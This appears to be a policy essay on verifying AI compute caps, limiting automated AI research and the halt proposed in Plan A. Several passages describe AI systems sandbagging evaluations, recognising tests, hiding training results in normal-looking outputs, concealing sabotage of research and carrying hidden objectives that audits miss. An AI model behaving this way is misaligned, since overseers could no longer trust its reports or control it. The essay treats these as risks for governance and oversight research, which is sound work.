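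The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a joint regime called Plan A, in which the United States and China would audit each other's data centres. It estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the project, most chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. In a summary of a podcast about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox put about 99% of AI compute in large sites that governments could declare. However, the project's members say in *Additional research for Plan A* that they had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

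A search based on customer records could miss many smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, despite US export controls. The central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute, but court cases and press investigations account for fewer than half of those chips.

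Some smugglers also know how to fool inspectors. In written testimony to Congress in 2025, Gregory Allen said some had been warned of a visit and copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines. If a third of China's chips arrived illegally, investigators who found every legal chip would still have to find more than 95% of the smuggled ones to miss only 1.5% of all the chips.

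The comparison is a little unfair to Plan A. Under export controls, China has no reason to help the United States find the chips, whereas a treaty would require it to search its own territory. Smuggled chips in a large data centre are also as visible as legal ones. The estimate is more believable if both governments cooperate than if one deliberately hides chips, but the treaty has to deal with the second case.

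Even a hidden 1.5% of China's computing power would be a lot of hardware. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips it can use remotely abroad. 1.5% of that is 42,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about 17 hours if they were all in one place. The AI Futures Project replies that a secret project of this size would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion.

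*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if trends continue, the largest AI supercomputer in 2030 will need two million chips and nine gigawatts of power, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Such a site would be impossible to hide. But the paper also suggests that power shortages may lead companies to spread training over several sites. Once they have worked out how to do this efficiently, a government that wanted to evade a cap could use the same methods to train across many small sites, which would be harder to find.

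### Tracking new chips

New chips should be easier to track because inspectors can start at the factory. Under the MIRI draft, they would follow each chip through manufacture, packaging and sale until its owner installed it at a declared site. Owners would give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, to keep anyone from reporting chips as scrap and repairing them later.

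Scher and colleagues would control the machines that make chips more tightly than the chips themselves. A chip is useful for only a few years, but a country that joined the treaty, built factories and then left could go on producing chips for much longer. The Executive Council would therefore have to approve each sale of chipmaking equipment unanimously. It could also limit annual production to prevent any country from building up a large reserve.

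Plan A would likewise make factories, buyers and data centres register with the government and accept inspections. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay from July 2026, compares this to the ordinary regulation of foods such as eggs or milk. The comparison is reasonable for a company with a large data centre, but it fits less well with the search for someone who has put 20 chips in a basement, for which the MIRI draft would need informants and sting operations.

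### Telling training from use

Under a halt, people could still use existing AI systems, so inspectors would have to check what known chips were doing as well as where they were. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors must confirm both that a data centre did the work it declared and that no chips, at that site or elsewhere, are doing undeclared work. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, describe six layers of verification that could provide this evidence.

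| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | Insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips, so analysts can compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how hard chips are working, and a trusted cluster repeats some of the declared work | Important technical problems are unsolved |
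| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Investigators question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Each layer, if fully developed, could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. However, only the last three could start soon. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but they expect that cheaters could evade the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress.

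Baker and colleagues' methods are also meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the MIRI cap of 10^24. A treaty with that cap would therefore have to detect smaller projects than these methods are meant for.

The simplest way to limit training while still allowing use is to slow the connections between chips. Chips must exchange far more data to train a large model than to run it, so chips joined by slow cables can answer users' questions but are poor at conventional training. However, researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, and a developer could use them to evade the cap.

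Inspectors could also check what the chips are computing. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, describes how to do this without showing inspectors private data. Network taps record what goes into and out of the chips. The data centre's owner keeps the records and gives inspectors only a signed hash of each, a digital fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. Inspectors then choose some records at random. The owner enters these into a sealed computer system, which repeats the calculations and reports whether the results match.

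Random checks can be very effective. If 1% of the records conceal forbidden work and inspectors check 500 at random, they have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that does. But inspectors can find only what the records contain, so they also need to know that the recorded work accounts for nearly everything the chips did. Baker and colleagues want power meters as well for this reason.

A data centre could also hide the results of training inside answers that look normal. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, inspectors would need to do only one of three things to prevent this: account for more than 95% of the computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or cut the room for hidden messages in the outputs to below 0.01%. The post's author knew of no prototype that could do any of them.

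Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the site's price, though monitoring the much heavier traffic inside is harder. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first equipment for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion, and that verification might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

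Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. The AI Futures Project thinks the technology could be ready in one or two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, concludes that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher and colleagues expect security features built into chips to take two to five years to develop. Until the technology is ready, their draft would keep inspectors at the sites and make owners switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify.

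### What a training cap misses

Even if nobody trains a model above the cap, a fast takeoff might come from further training of existing models, heavier use of them, or better software.

Developers often improve a finished model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Aguirre notes that reaching a given ability this way can take considerably less compute than starting from nothing. A cap that applied only to new models would not cover this training. The MIRI draft covers it with the limit of 10^23 FLOP, but that limit is hard to enforce because many capable models are freely available and 16 chips are enough to exceed it within months. The rule would also have to add up successive runs on the same model, or developers could split one long run into several short ones. Slowing the connections between chips also helps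 less here, because the model spends much of the run attempting tasks, which can look like ordinary use to someone measuring network traffic.

A training cap does not restrict a takeoff driven by inference, the running of models that already exist. By Aguirre's figures for a system like GPT-4, a data centre with 100,000 H100s working at 40% of their maximum could run between 4,000 and 40,000 copies at human speed. All of them could work on AI research without anyone training a new model. Aguirre's proposed speed limit would slow each copy but not limit their number. A limit on inference would have to cover the total compute used for a given kind of work, so inspectors would need to know what the copies were doing.

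Scher and colleagues concede that dangerous use is much harder to detect than training. They focused on training partly because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. That assumption no longer seems to hold, given the share of its own research that Anthropic now reports handing to AI systems. Scher and colleagues say that once a system can automate much of AI development, governments must control its use as well as its training. A cap on training alone will therefore achieve less the longer governments take to agree on it.

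The effect of a cap on a software-driven takeoff is harder to judge. The nine doublings in Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation would make software 512 times better. If each doubling halves the compute needed for a given capability, one that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP at the start would take about 10^24 at the end. A developer could then reach it without breaking the cap.

Whether software could improve that much under a cap depends on whether researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle. If researchers do need experiments that large, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would hold them back and might stall the feedback loop. If small ones are enough, the cap would hardly slow them. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete about 3,500 runs of 10^21 FLOP every day, each a tenth of the size at which the MIRI draft begins to require approval.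 The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, whatever the size of the run.

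## Limits on automated AI research

A limit on automated AI research restricts how much AI research AI systems may do, or how soon a new system may help build its successor. It directly targets the feedback loop behind a software-driven takeoff, in which AI systems help build better ones. A compute cap doesn't do this directly, because it controls how developers train systems rather than what those systems do after training. Under a limit on automated research, companies could still sell their models for other purposes.

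Requiring even a little human work on each research project could greatly limit how much AI speeds up research. If people had to do a tenth of the labour, a company with a fixed staff could finish at most ten times as many projects as it could without AI, even if AI did the rest instantly. If they had to do a hundredth, the limit would be a hundred times as many. Better AI might still make each project more productive, so such a rule would slow the feedback loop but not necessarily stop it.

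### Three proposals from 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including some senior executives, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories warned that automated research might push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that society might need more time. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

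The letter's signatories want governments to be able to slow automated research if they later decide to. The letter does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. The signatories want an international effort because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem among the companies. The letter is good evidence that many people close to the work take the danger seriously, but it proposes no particular limits, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

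Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested the letter's reasoning in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a paper for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They found some empirical support for the claim that companies are close to fully automating AI research, and mixed evidence that automation is already speeding up AI progress. Anthropic's own benchmarking showed its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, but as of August 2026 Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent acceleration. They thought the claims about serious risks and about pacing as the remedy rested more on qualitative arguments.

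Fist and colleagues therefore propose a conditional limit. The government would specify which kinds of automated research were likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move staff and compute into spreading existing AI more widely, or into research on safety and society's defences. They say that AI could still improve much faster than it does today under this limit. They mainly want to avoid a jump as large as Mythos every week or every day.

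Until then, they recommend 23 "low-regret" measures, meant to be worth taking even if the danger is small. One would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. Another would build a data centre whose work outsiders could fully verify. Others would extend the American lead in AI, partly through tighter chip controls. Fist and Khan also published their case in the newsletter Noahpinion, where a reader objected that extending the lead would presumably mean speeding up the internal research that pacing is supposed to restrain. Fist and Khan want a lead because it would give the United States more time to manage the risks, but that works only if the country eventually slows down and gives up some of its lead.

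In September 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed some more direct restraints. They want policymakers to consider requiring companies to meet set conditions before continuing development, and limiting how far capabilities may rise in a given period. Governments could also prepare ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres, and could require some automated research to run on networks with no outside connection. They want these tools ready in advance because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. Like Fist and colleagues, they leave the thresholds for others to set.

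These ideas, together with stricter ones from other researchers, give five forms of limit.

| Form | What it measures | Who would check | An obvious way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | AI's share of research, use of compute, incidents | Government office or auditor | Convenient definitions |
| Condition for continuing | Safeguards or staff understanding | Auditors inside the company | Coaching staff before an audit |
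| Ceiling on capability gains | Rise in test scores over a period | Outside testers | Keeping the best model away from testers |
| Compute quota | Compute spent on internal research | Data centre inspectors | Labelling research as customer use |
| Outright ban | Any forbidden research | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Small secret clusters |

### Reporting and the choice of a trigger

A reporting duty would not slow automation by itself, but the other limits need the information it would provide. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests 14 measures of how far automation has gone and whether people can still oversee it. Six of them illustrate what a regulator might watch for.

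| Indicator | Change that would cause concern | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to reach a fixed test score | Large, sustained falls | Automation may not be the cause |
| AI's role in major decisions, such as launching a training run | Staff adopt its advice with little change | Staff may understate its role |
| How researchers spend their time | Less research, more directing of AI | Company priorities may have changed |
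| Defects in AI-produced work | More defects, or later discovery | Reviewers may miss errors typical of AI |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | More frequent or more serious attempts | AI systems may conceal them |
| Share of deliberate test sabotage that monitors catch | A falling share | Tests may not resemble real work |

Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend reading the indicators together because no single one is reliable enough. They would be seriously concerned, for example, if AI took a larger part in major decisions while defects in its work also increased. Some of the most useful figures are also the most commercially sensitive, so companies might report them to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. A government could learn from an industry total that research was accelerating, but not which company had crossed a threshold.

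The definition of automation can decide whether a company is over the limit. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic rates its work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026 counts only the work that Claude "led" under a person's supervision, but Claude at least "collaborated" on more than 90%. Anthropic would therefore have been well below a 50% limit on the first definition and far above it on the second. Anthropic has said that it used its own models to make these ratings, so an outside auditor would need to repeat them.

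*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which reports the conclusions of a workshop of 20 experts, proposes another possible threshold. A company reaches it when giving up AI agents would hurt its software research more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. This is easy to understand but hard to measure, since a direct test would require the layoffs. The paper's second threshold is closer to a fast takeoff. A company reaches it when its AI agents could gain capabilities sufficient to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions within about a year and with little human help. They would have to do this with less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training. A limit imposed only after someone shows that a company has crossed this threshold might come too late.

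Clymer and colleagues intended both thresholds as aids to discussion, not triggers. Many researchers doubt that a good trigger exists. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. One respondent said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger of an intelligence explosion. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on automation, but neither has proposed a value at which it would slow down.

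Existing laws require little of this information. Chan and colleagues cite California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and conclude that the mandatory rules either cover internal research use inadequately or don't specify which indicators companies must report. SB 53 requires large developers to give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but a company can comply without disclosing how much of its research is done by AI. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News.

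Rules that apply only when a company releases a model miss the most relevant systems, because companies use new models internally first. In a September statement (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on the companies to slow down together, which those laws do not require. They described coordinated pacing as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

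### Conditions for continuing

A regulator could let a company continue automated research only while its safeguards met a standard. Clymer and colleagues suggest that, at a minimum, developers should understand how their systems are trained and tested, detect AI agents that misuse large amounts of compute, quickly tell their governments about catastrophic risks, and stop thieves and AI systems from copying critical software. They estimate that most such safeguards take more than two years to prepare. A government that waited until research had begun to accelerate might therefore set conditions that no company could meet in time.

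Bodkin and colleagues would make human understanding a condition for automated AI research. They worry that AI will produce more work than people can keep up with long before it produces anything too difficult for an expert to understand. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that the volume of code had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

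Under one proposal, independent auditors would choose a piece of research and study it without telling the people responsible. They would then question those people for perhaps 90 minutes, as in a doctoral defense, without letting them use AI to answer. At least one person would have to understand each important aspect of the work. If the team failed, the company would have to pause all releases, including internal ones, of systems that depended on that work. After repeated failures, the unit would lose permission to release anything and would have to withdraw systems already in use.

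A company could audit only a sample of its work. If a quarter of all projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same number of audits gives a 58% chance, and the company would need 90 to reach 99%. These figures assume that failures are independent. Auditors could improve the odds by choosing work that showed signs of hasty review.

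Staff might try to learn the material after receiving notice, so the auditors would hold the meeting soon afterwards and look for documents showing what people understood when they approved the work. A harder problem is that the audits deliberately do not cover the model's internal workings. Contributors must explain the code, the design and the experiments, but not why the resulting model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can do that reliably. The audits could catch sabotage in code that nobody had read, but a team could still pass after training a model with a hidden objective.

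The audits would also slow research because people need time to understand what they are auditing. A company might see this delay as a drawback, but for someone worried about a fast takeoff it is one of the main benefits.

### Ceilings on capability and on the models that do research

A ceiling on capability gains is the most direct limit on the speed of takeoff. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests measuring capability with a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, preferably with some private tests that companies cannot practise on. Outside testers would need access to unreleased models. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had recently been rising by about 14 points a year, so a ceiling of 28 points a year would allow progress at up to twice that rate.

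A model could make a dangerous jump in hacking ability while improving slowly at everything else, and its average score could still stay within the limit. Companies could also keep their strongest model away from the testers, or train it to do badly on the tests. Some models might underperform without any instruction from the company, since frontier models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Nobody can predict a model's score precisely before training it, so a company might discover only after training that its model had exceeded the limit. The regulator could forbid the company to use the model, but would then have to make sure that nobody used or stole it.

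The AI Futures Project also proposes limiting which models may do AI research. Its best guess is that companies should use only models that finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. New models could then feed back into research at most twice in the first eighteen months. This sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, and in his analysis such a minimum keeps growth finite. The delay would also postpone when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own aims.

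Inspectors could check a model's training date more easily than its capabilities. The rule would have to restart the nine-month delay after any further training, or a company could keep improving an old model and call it the same one. The rule would still not cover gains that need no new training, such as better tools for the existing model or more copies of it. It would therefore restrain a takeoff driven by successive new models much better than one driven by these other gains.

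### A quota for research compute

Another approach would ration the hardware that models use for research, without restricting the models themselves. The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, by felipecalerof, combines three restrictions. A hard cap would limit the total compute a company could spend on internal research and development. Below the cap, a progressive tax would make each additional unit more expensive. A separate cap on individual training runs would provide some protection if companies evaded the first two restrictions. The hard cap is for dangers that could arise suddenly, such as misalignment, and the tax is for those that grow more gradually. The hard cap would probably do the most to prevent a fast takeoff, because a company that expected to gain enormously from winning the race might pay almost any tax.

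The quota would have to be very small to limit the number of automated researchers. By Chan and colleagues' central estimate, 1% of OpenAI's text output could support 200,000 automated researchers. The low end of their range is 20,000, while frontier companies employ only thousands of human researchers. A quota might do more to limit experiments. As with a training cap, though, a modest quota would work only if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models.

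Checking the quota also means deciding which computing counts as research. A company uses the same chips to serve customers, run experiments and power its engineers' coding assistants. It could also buy research from a supposedly independent contractor whose models run on the company's servers, and record that computing as sales. Chan, Padarath and colleagues include the distribution of compute among their indicators, but note that developers still need systems to classify how it is used. Inspectors would face the same problem under a halt and could use the network taps and sample checks that researchers have proposed for compute caps.

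### Banning the research

A ban on certain kinds of AI research would apply whether people or machines did the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance, using the MIRI draft treaty as an example, but leaves open exactly which research they would ban. Of its 28 candidate mechanisms, eight are aimed at secret projects, twelve at declared organisations such as AI companies, five at monitored chips and three at stopping the spread of dangerous models and methods. Scher acknowledges that five of the 28 would discourage or prevent violations without verifying anything in the usual sense.

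The main difficulty is that some of the research needs little hardware. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed would perform that many operations in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The MIRI draft would not require anyone to find them, since it lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites.

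However, Scher cites industry researchers who say that many ideas that look promising in small experiments fail at a larger scale. Anyone who wanted to advance the frontier would therefore need to test ideas on more hardware, which inspectors would be more likely to find. He also suggests reviewing the code for training runs on monitored clusters. If a secret group invented a better method on eight chips and then used it in a large declared data centre, reviewers might recognise it as new.

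A method's benefit can grow with scale, and people secretly breaking the limits could detect that growth in small experiments. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older network design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Anyone who ran only the smaller test would have badly underestimated the transformer. But the larger test would take one H100 little more than a minute, so a secret researcher could have run both, seen the advantage growing and guessed that it would continue. Experiments on small clusters may not be enough to prove that an idea works at the frontier, but they could still identify good ideas to try.

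Scher expects the law itself to deter most people. He informally estimates that a ban would reduce the effort going into frontier AI research to 1–10% of its previous level, as companies obeyed, investors withdrew and researchers avoided the risk of prison. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the ban. If algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion, a hundredfold gain in efficiency would take 42 to 420 years, rather than the roughly 4.2 years it takes when efficiency triples annually.

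That calculation assumes that research depends on people being willing to do it. Scher puts the number of relevant researchers at very roughly tens of thousands, few enough for governments to interview many of them and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But once AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, and could employ very few people who might back out or inform on it. A ban introduced before that point would therefore be much easier to verify than a later one.

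Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering most useful against secret projects. He would rely heavily on automated checks of code and of what AI systems are working on at declared companies. The checks would pass suspicious cases to people, and would depend on AI that users could not trick and that was not trying to sabotage the checks. He is unsure how easy verification would be, and considers data centres that inspectors do not know about the hardest problem.

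### Coding help, favoured companies and safety research

Critics can object that nobody can separate automated AI research from ordinary programming. An assistant that fixes a bug in a bank's website can fix one in a training program, and AI companies use such assistants in almost all their technical work. One of Scher's examples is a rule that no more than 5% of a model's training data could be code. This would make future models less useful to millions of programmers who do no AI research. Limits that apply only inside leading AI companies avoid much of this harm. Restricting the age of the models these companies use for research, or how much compute they use for it, also spares regulators from judging every line of code. But a rule tracks automated AI research less closely the more it relies on such simple measures.

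A company could also conceal its internal use of AI, because outsiders may not have seen its most capable system. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues noted that the American and British AI institutes tested models only before public release and could not track those used inside companies. The usual proposal is to place auditors inside the companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting outside evaluators. Auditors would also help when a company was honest but mistaken. OpenAI could not have reported the attack on Hugging Face as it happened, because it did not know about it at the time.

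A limit might also help one company at the expense of others. Chan and colleagues warn that a poorly designed mechanism could let a government slow research everywhere except at a company it favoured. The quota formula could also create bias. Letting every company use the same amount of compute for research would restrict the largest company first and let smaller ones catch up, while letting each use the same percentage of its compute would preserve the largest company's advantage. Fist and colleagues say that near-term policies should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies or create a regulatory apparatus that officials are likely to misuse. Published rules and independent auditors would make favouritism easier to see, but regulators would still have to choose one of those two formulas or a compromise between them.

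The most important objection to prevention is that a limit could slow safety research too. Carlsmith's plan for solving alignment relies on AI systems to do much of the work, and a blanket limit would restrict those systems as well. If it slowed safety and capabilities research equally, people would have more time to think and governments more time to act, but automated alignment research would be no further ahead when dangerous systems arrived. Fist and colleagues would therefore direct the staff and compute freed by a limit towards safety. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that companies track whether AI is speeding up safety research as much as other research, and suspect that safety may lag because its progress is harder to measure.

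Exempting safety research would create a loophole unless somebody could distinguish it from capabilities research. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data that made an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 behave better. That was alignment research, but it also helped to automate a stage in producing a commercial model. A company with a generous exemption could describe much of its research as alignment research too. Auditors would have to examine what each project changed, including whether it made the next model more capable, before allowing it to use more compute or a newer model than the limit permitted.

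## Stopping now, stopping later or slowing down

A halt freezes what AI systems can do, but chip production, research and data generation may continue. If a large enough overhang of chips, ideas and data builds up, ending the halt could cause the jump in capabilities that governments had hoped to avoid. A halt might therefore prevent a fast takeoff or only postpone one, depending on what it covers, how people use the time and how it ends.

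### What builds up during a halt

The overhang in chips is the easiest to picture. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote Plan A, expects the world's stock of compute to keep growing exponentially. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says that if an agreement collapsed and the race resumed, developers might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as without the delay. If they could spread the work over all their chips, a 90-day training run would take nine days with ten times as many chips and less than one day with a hundred times as many. Chan and colleagues' 20 million automated researchers would become 200 million or 2 billion.

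Better methods could also accumulate during a halt. Researchers could develop them on paper or in small experiments, then apply them all at once when large training runs became legal again. If efficiency kept tripling every year, it would rise 59,000-fold in ten years. Progress would probably be much slower than that, because nobody could test ideas at full scale and fewer people would work on them.

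Data may matter least, since the supply of ordinary text grows slowly. But companies would keep running their existing systems during a halt, and could record which tasks those systems failed and how people corrected them. Developers could train the next model on years of these records as soon as the halt ended.

Gains from more chips and better methods multiply each other. Suppose the stock of chips grows a hundredfold in ten years unless the halt limits production. Suppose also that methods improve at half today's pace, or at a tenth of it if the halt restricts research. The table shows how much more developers could do after ten years than at the start.

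| What the halt covers | Growth in chips | Gain from methods | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 100-fold | 243-fold | About 24,000-fold |
| Training runs and research | 100-fold | 3-fold | 300-fold |
| Training runs, research and chip production | None | 3-fold | 3-fold |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show why overhang is a much better argument against a narrow halt than against a broad one. The MIRI draft restricts research and would let its Executive Council limit chip production, so it could come close to the scenario in the last row. If factories stopped making AI chips altogether, the stock would shrink as old chips wore out.

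A planned end to a halt is much safer than a collapse. Governments could raise the limits gradually, and researchers could study each new system before developers built the next. After a collapse, a developer might go straight to a model far more capable than anything researchers had examined.

### A rising ceiling and a late pause

Plan A is meant to avoid both a race and a long standstill. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Ryan Greenblatt, one of six authors listed in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, has elsewhere advised aiming most effort at situations with little political will.

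In the scenario, the United States proposes a joint regime after several alarms like the one over Mythos. China accepts because it shares some of the United States' fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. McGuire, the former US official, expects China to refuse because he thinks it is close enough to believe it can still win.

*Introducing Plan A* describes companies training new models in monitored data centres in the early 2030s, up to a ceiling on capabilities that both governments raise at the same rate. The models are available to everyone in the world. In the mid-2030s, the two governments stop at systems about as capable as the most brilliant people, and put enormous numbers of them to work on alignment and other problems. The systems stay in data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems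 from other companies and countries monitor them.

In Plan A, if everyone is confident around 2040 that the systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, while people still run ordinary policy. An intelligence explosion begins soon afterwards. By the definitions used here, Plan A is a managed slowdown followed by a halt, and it aims to postpone the intelligence explosion until people are ready for it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can delay superintelligence but can't prevent it.

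Kokotajlo says the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. He thinks human researchers alone might not solve it in a decade, but that a billion aligned AI researchers thinking a hundred times as fast as people could plausibly do so in a few years.

Plan A allows so much progress before stopping because more capable systems can do more of the safety research, and researchers can study systems closer to the dangerous ones. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that a good five-year slowdown could therefore reduce the risk more than a ten-year pause at a low level of capability. For example, a long pause before anyone had invented the transformer might have produced safety research that was mostly useless for today's models.

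A slowdown would also let developers choose a safer design even if it is less efficient. The author calls this loss of efficiency a safety tax. Developers could, for example, agree to build only models whose written reasoning people can monitor, and use extra compute to make up for the lost performance. A company in a race can't easily do this if its rivals refuse.

A rising ceiling requires more of governments than a fixed one, though, because the two sides would have to agree repeatedly on how capable the next systems should be allowed to be and whether the evidence of their safety is good enough. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A is only half a deal because it has no procedures for making decisions. The plan explains in detail how governments would see what every data centre is doing, but they could have all this information and still disagree about what to allow.

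### Publishing the research and guarding the chips

Plan A would require companies to publish how they train their models, including the architectures and alignment techniques, and what happens in their research data centres. The companies would keep the model weights and their customers' conversations private. Outside researchers could then look for unsafe practices and hidden biases, and each country could regulate its own companies while seeing what other countries allowed. Companies would also have less reason to hunt for better methods, because their competitors could copy them at once.

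The obvious drawback is that secret projects could copy them too. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* compares this rule with two more secretive ones.

| Rule | Share of progress that hidden projects could use | Share of safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish almost all code and methods | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors release redacted reports | 24% | 40% |
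| Isolated auditors send out almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

By these estimates, which are one author's, publishing would help a cheat about five times as much as the strictest rule would, but it would let far more people check whether the systems are safe. Publishing could also discourage safety research, since companies could copy that from each other too. The author suggests funding safety research with large subsidies.

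Commenters on *AI 2040* at the Alignment Forum also warn that new methods might make openly available models dangerous, and that companies might still compete to be first with an improvement even if others could soon copy it. Governments that regretted publication could not make the methods secret again.

This fits awkwardly with the plan's aim of making progress reversible. Under the plan, most gains in capability are meant to come from adding chips, because governments can guard chips and, if necessary, destroy them. That means deliberately building up a compute overhang. The same author calls the extra compute "dry tinder" and warns that, if the deal broke down, it could easily leave the world in more danger than if there had been no slowdown.

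The proposed solution is to put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. Each country's new chips would then be close to its rival and hard to defend. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own new chips to stop the other from seizing them. Both would return to smaller agreed stockpiles that reflected the balance of power before the deal. Kokotajlo also suggests switches that would let each side disable the other's new chips.

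If this worked, a collapse of the deal would bring back roughly the old race instead of a faster one. But both governments would have to place some of their most valuable industrial assets within easy reach of their main rival and trust the destruction switches to work during a crisis. A government that secretly planned to leave the deal would also have a strong reason to tamper with the switches first.

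### How long an agreement might last

The AI Futures Project would rather not wait much beyond 2040 because it expects agreements to fail. *Introducing Plan A* gives the example of New START, the successor to the 1991 treaty on nuclear weapons. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

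If an agreement has the same chance of collapsing every year, even a small chance adds up quickly. With a 5% chance of collapse each year, the agreement's chance of lasting n years is 0.95^n.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Chance of lasting 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 6.7% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The last row matches an estimate by one of Plan A's authors that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. Because the 50% includes agreements that survive in a weaker form, the chance of outright collapse should be lower. The yearly risk would also change over time, perhaps falling as governments got used to inspections, or rising as chips improved and cheating became easier.

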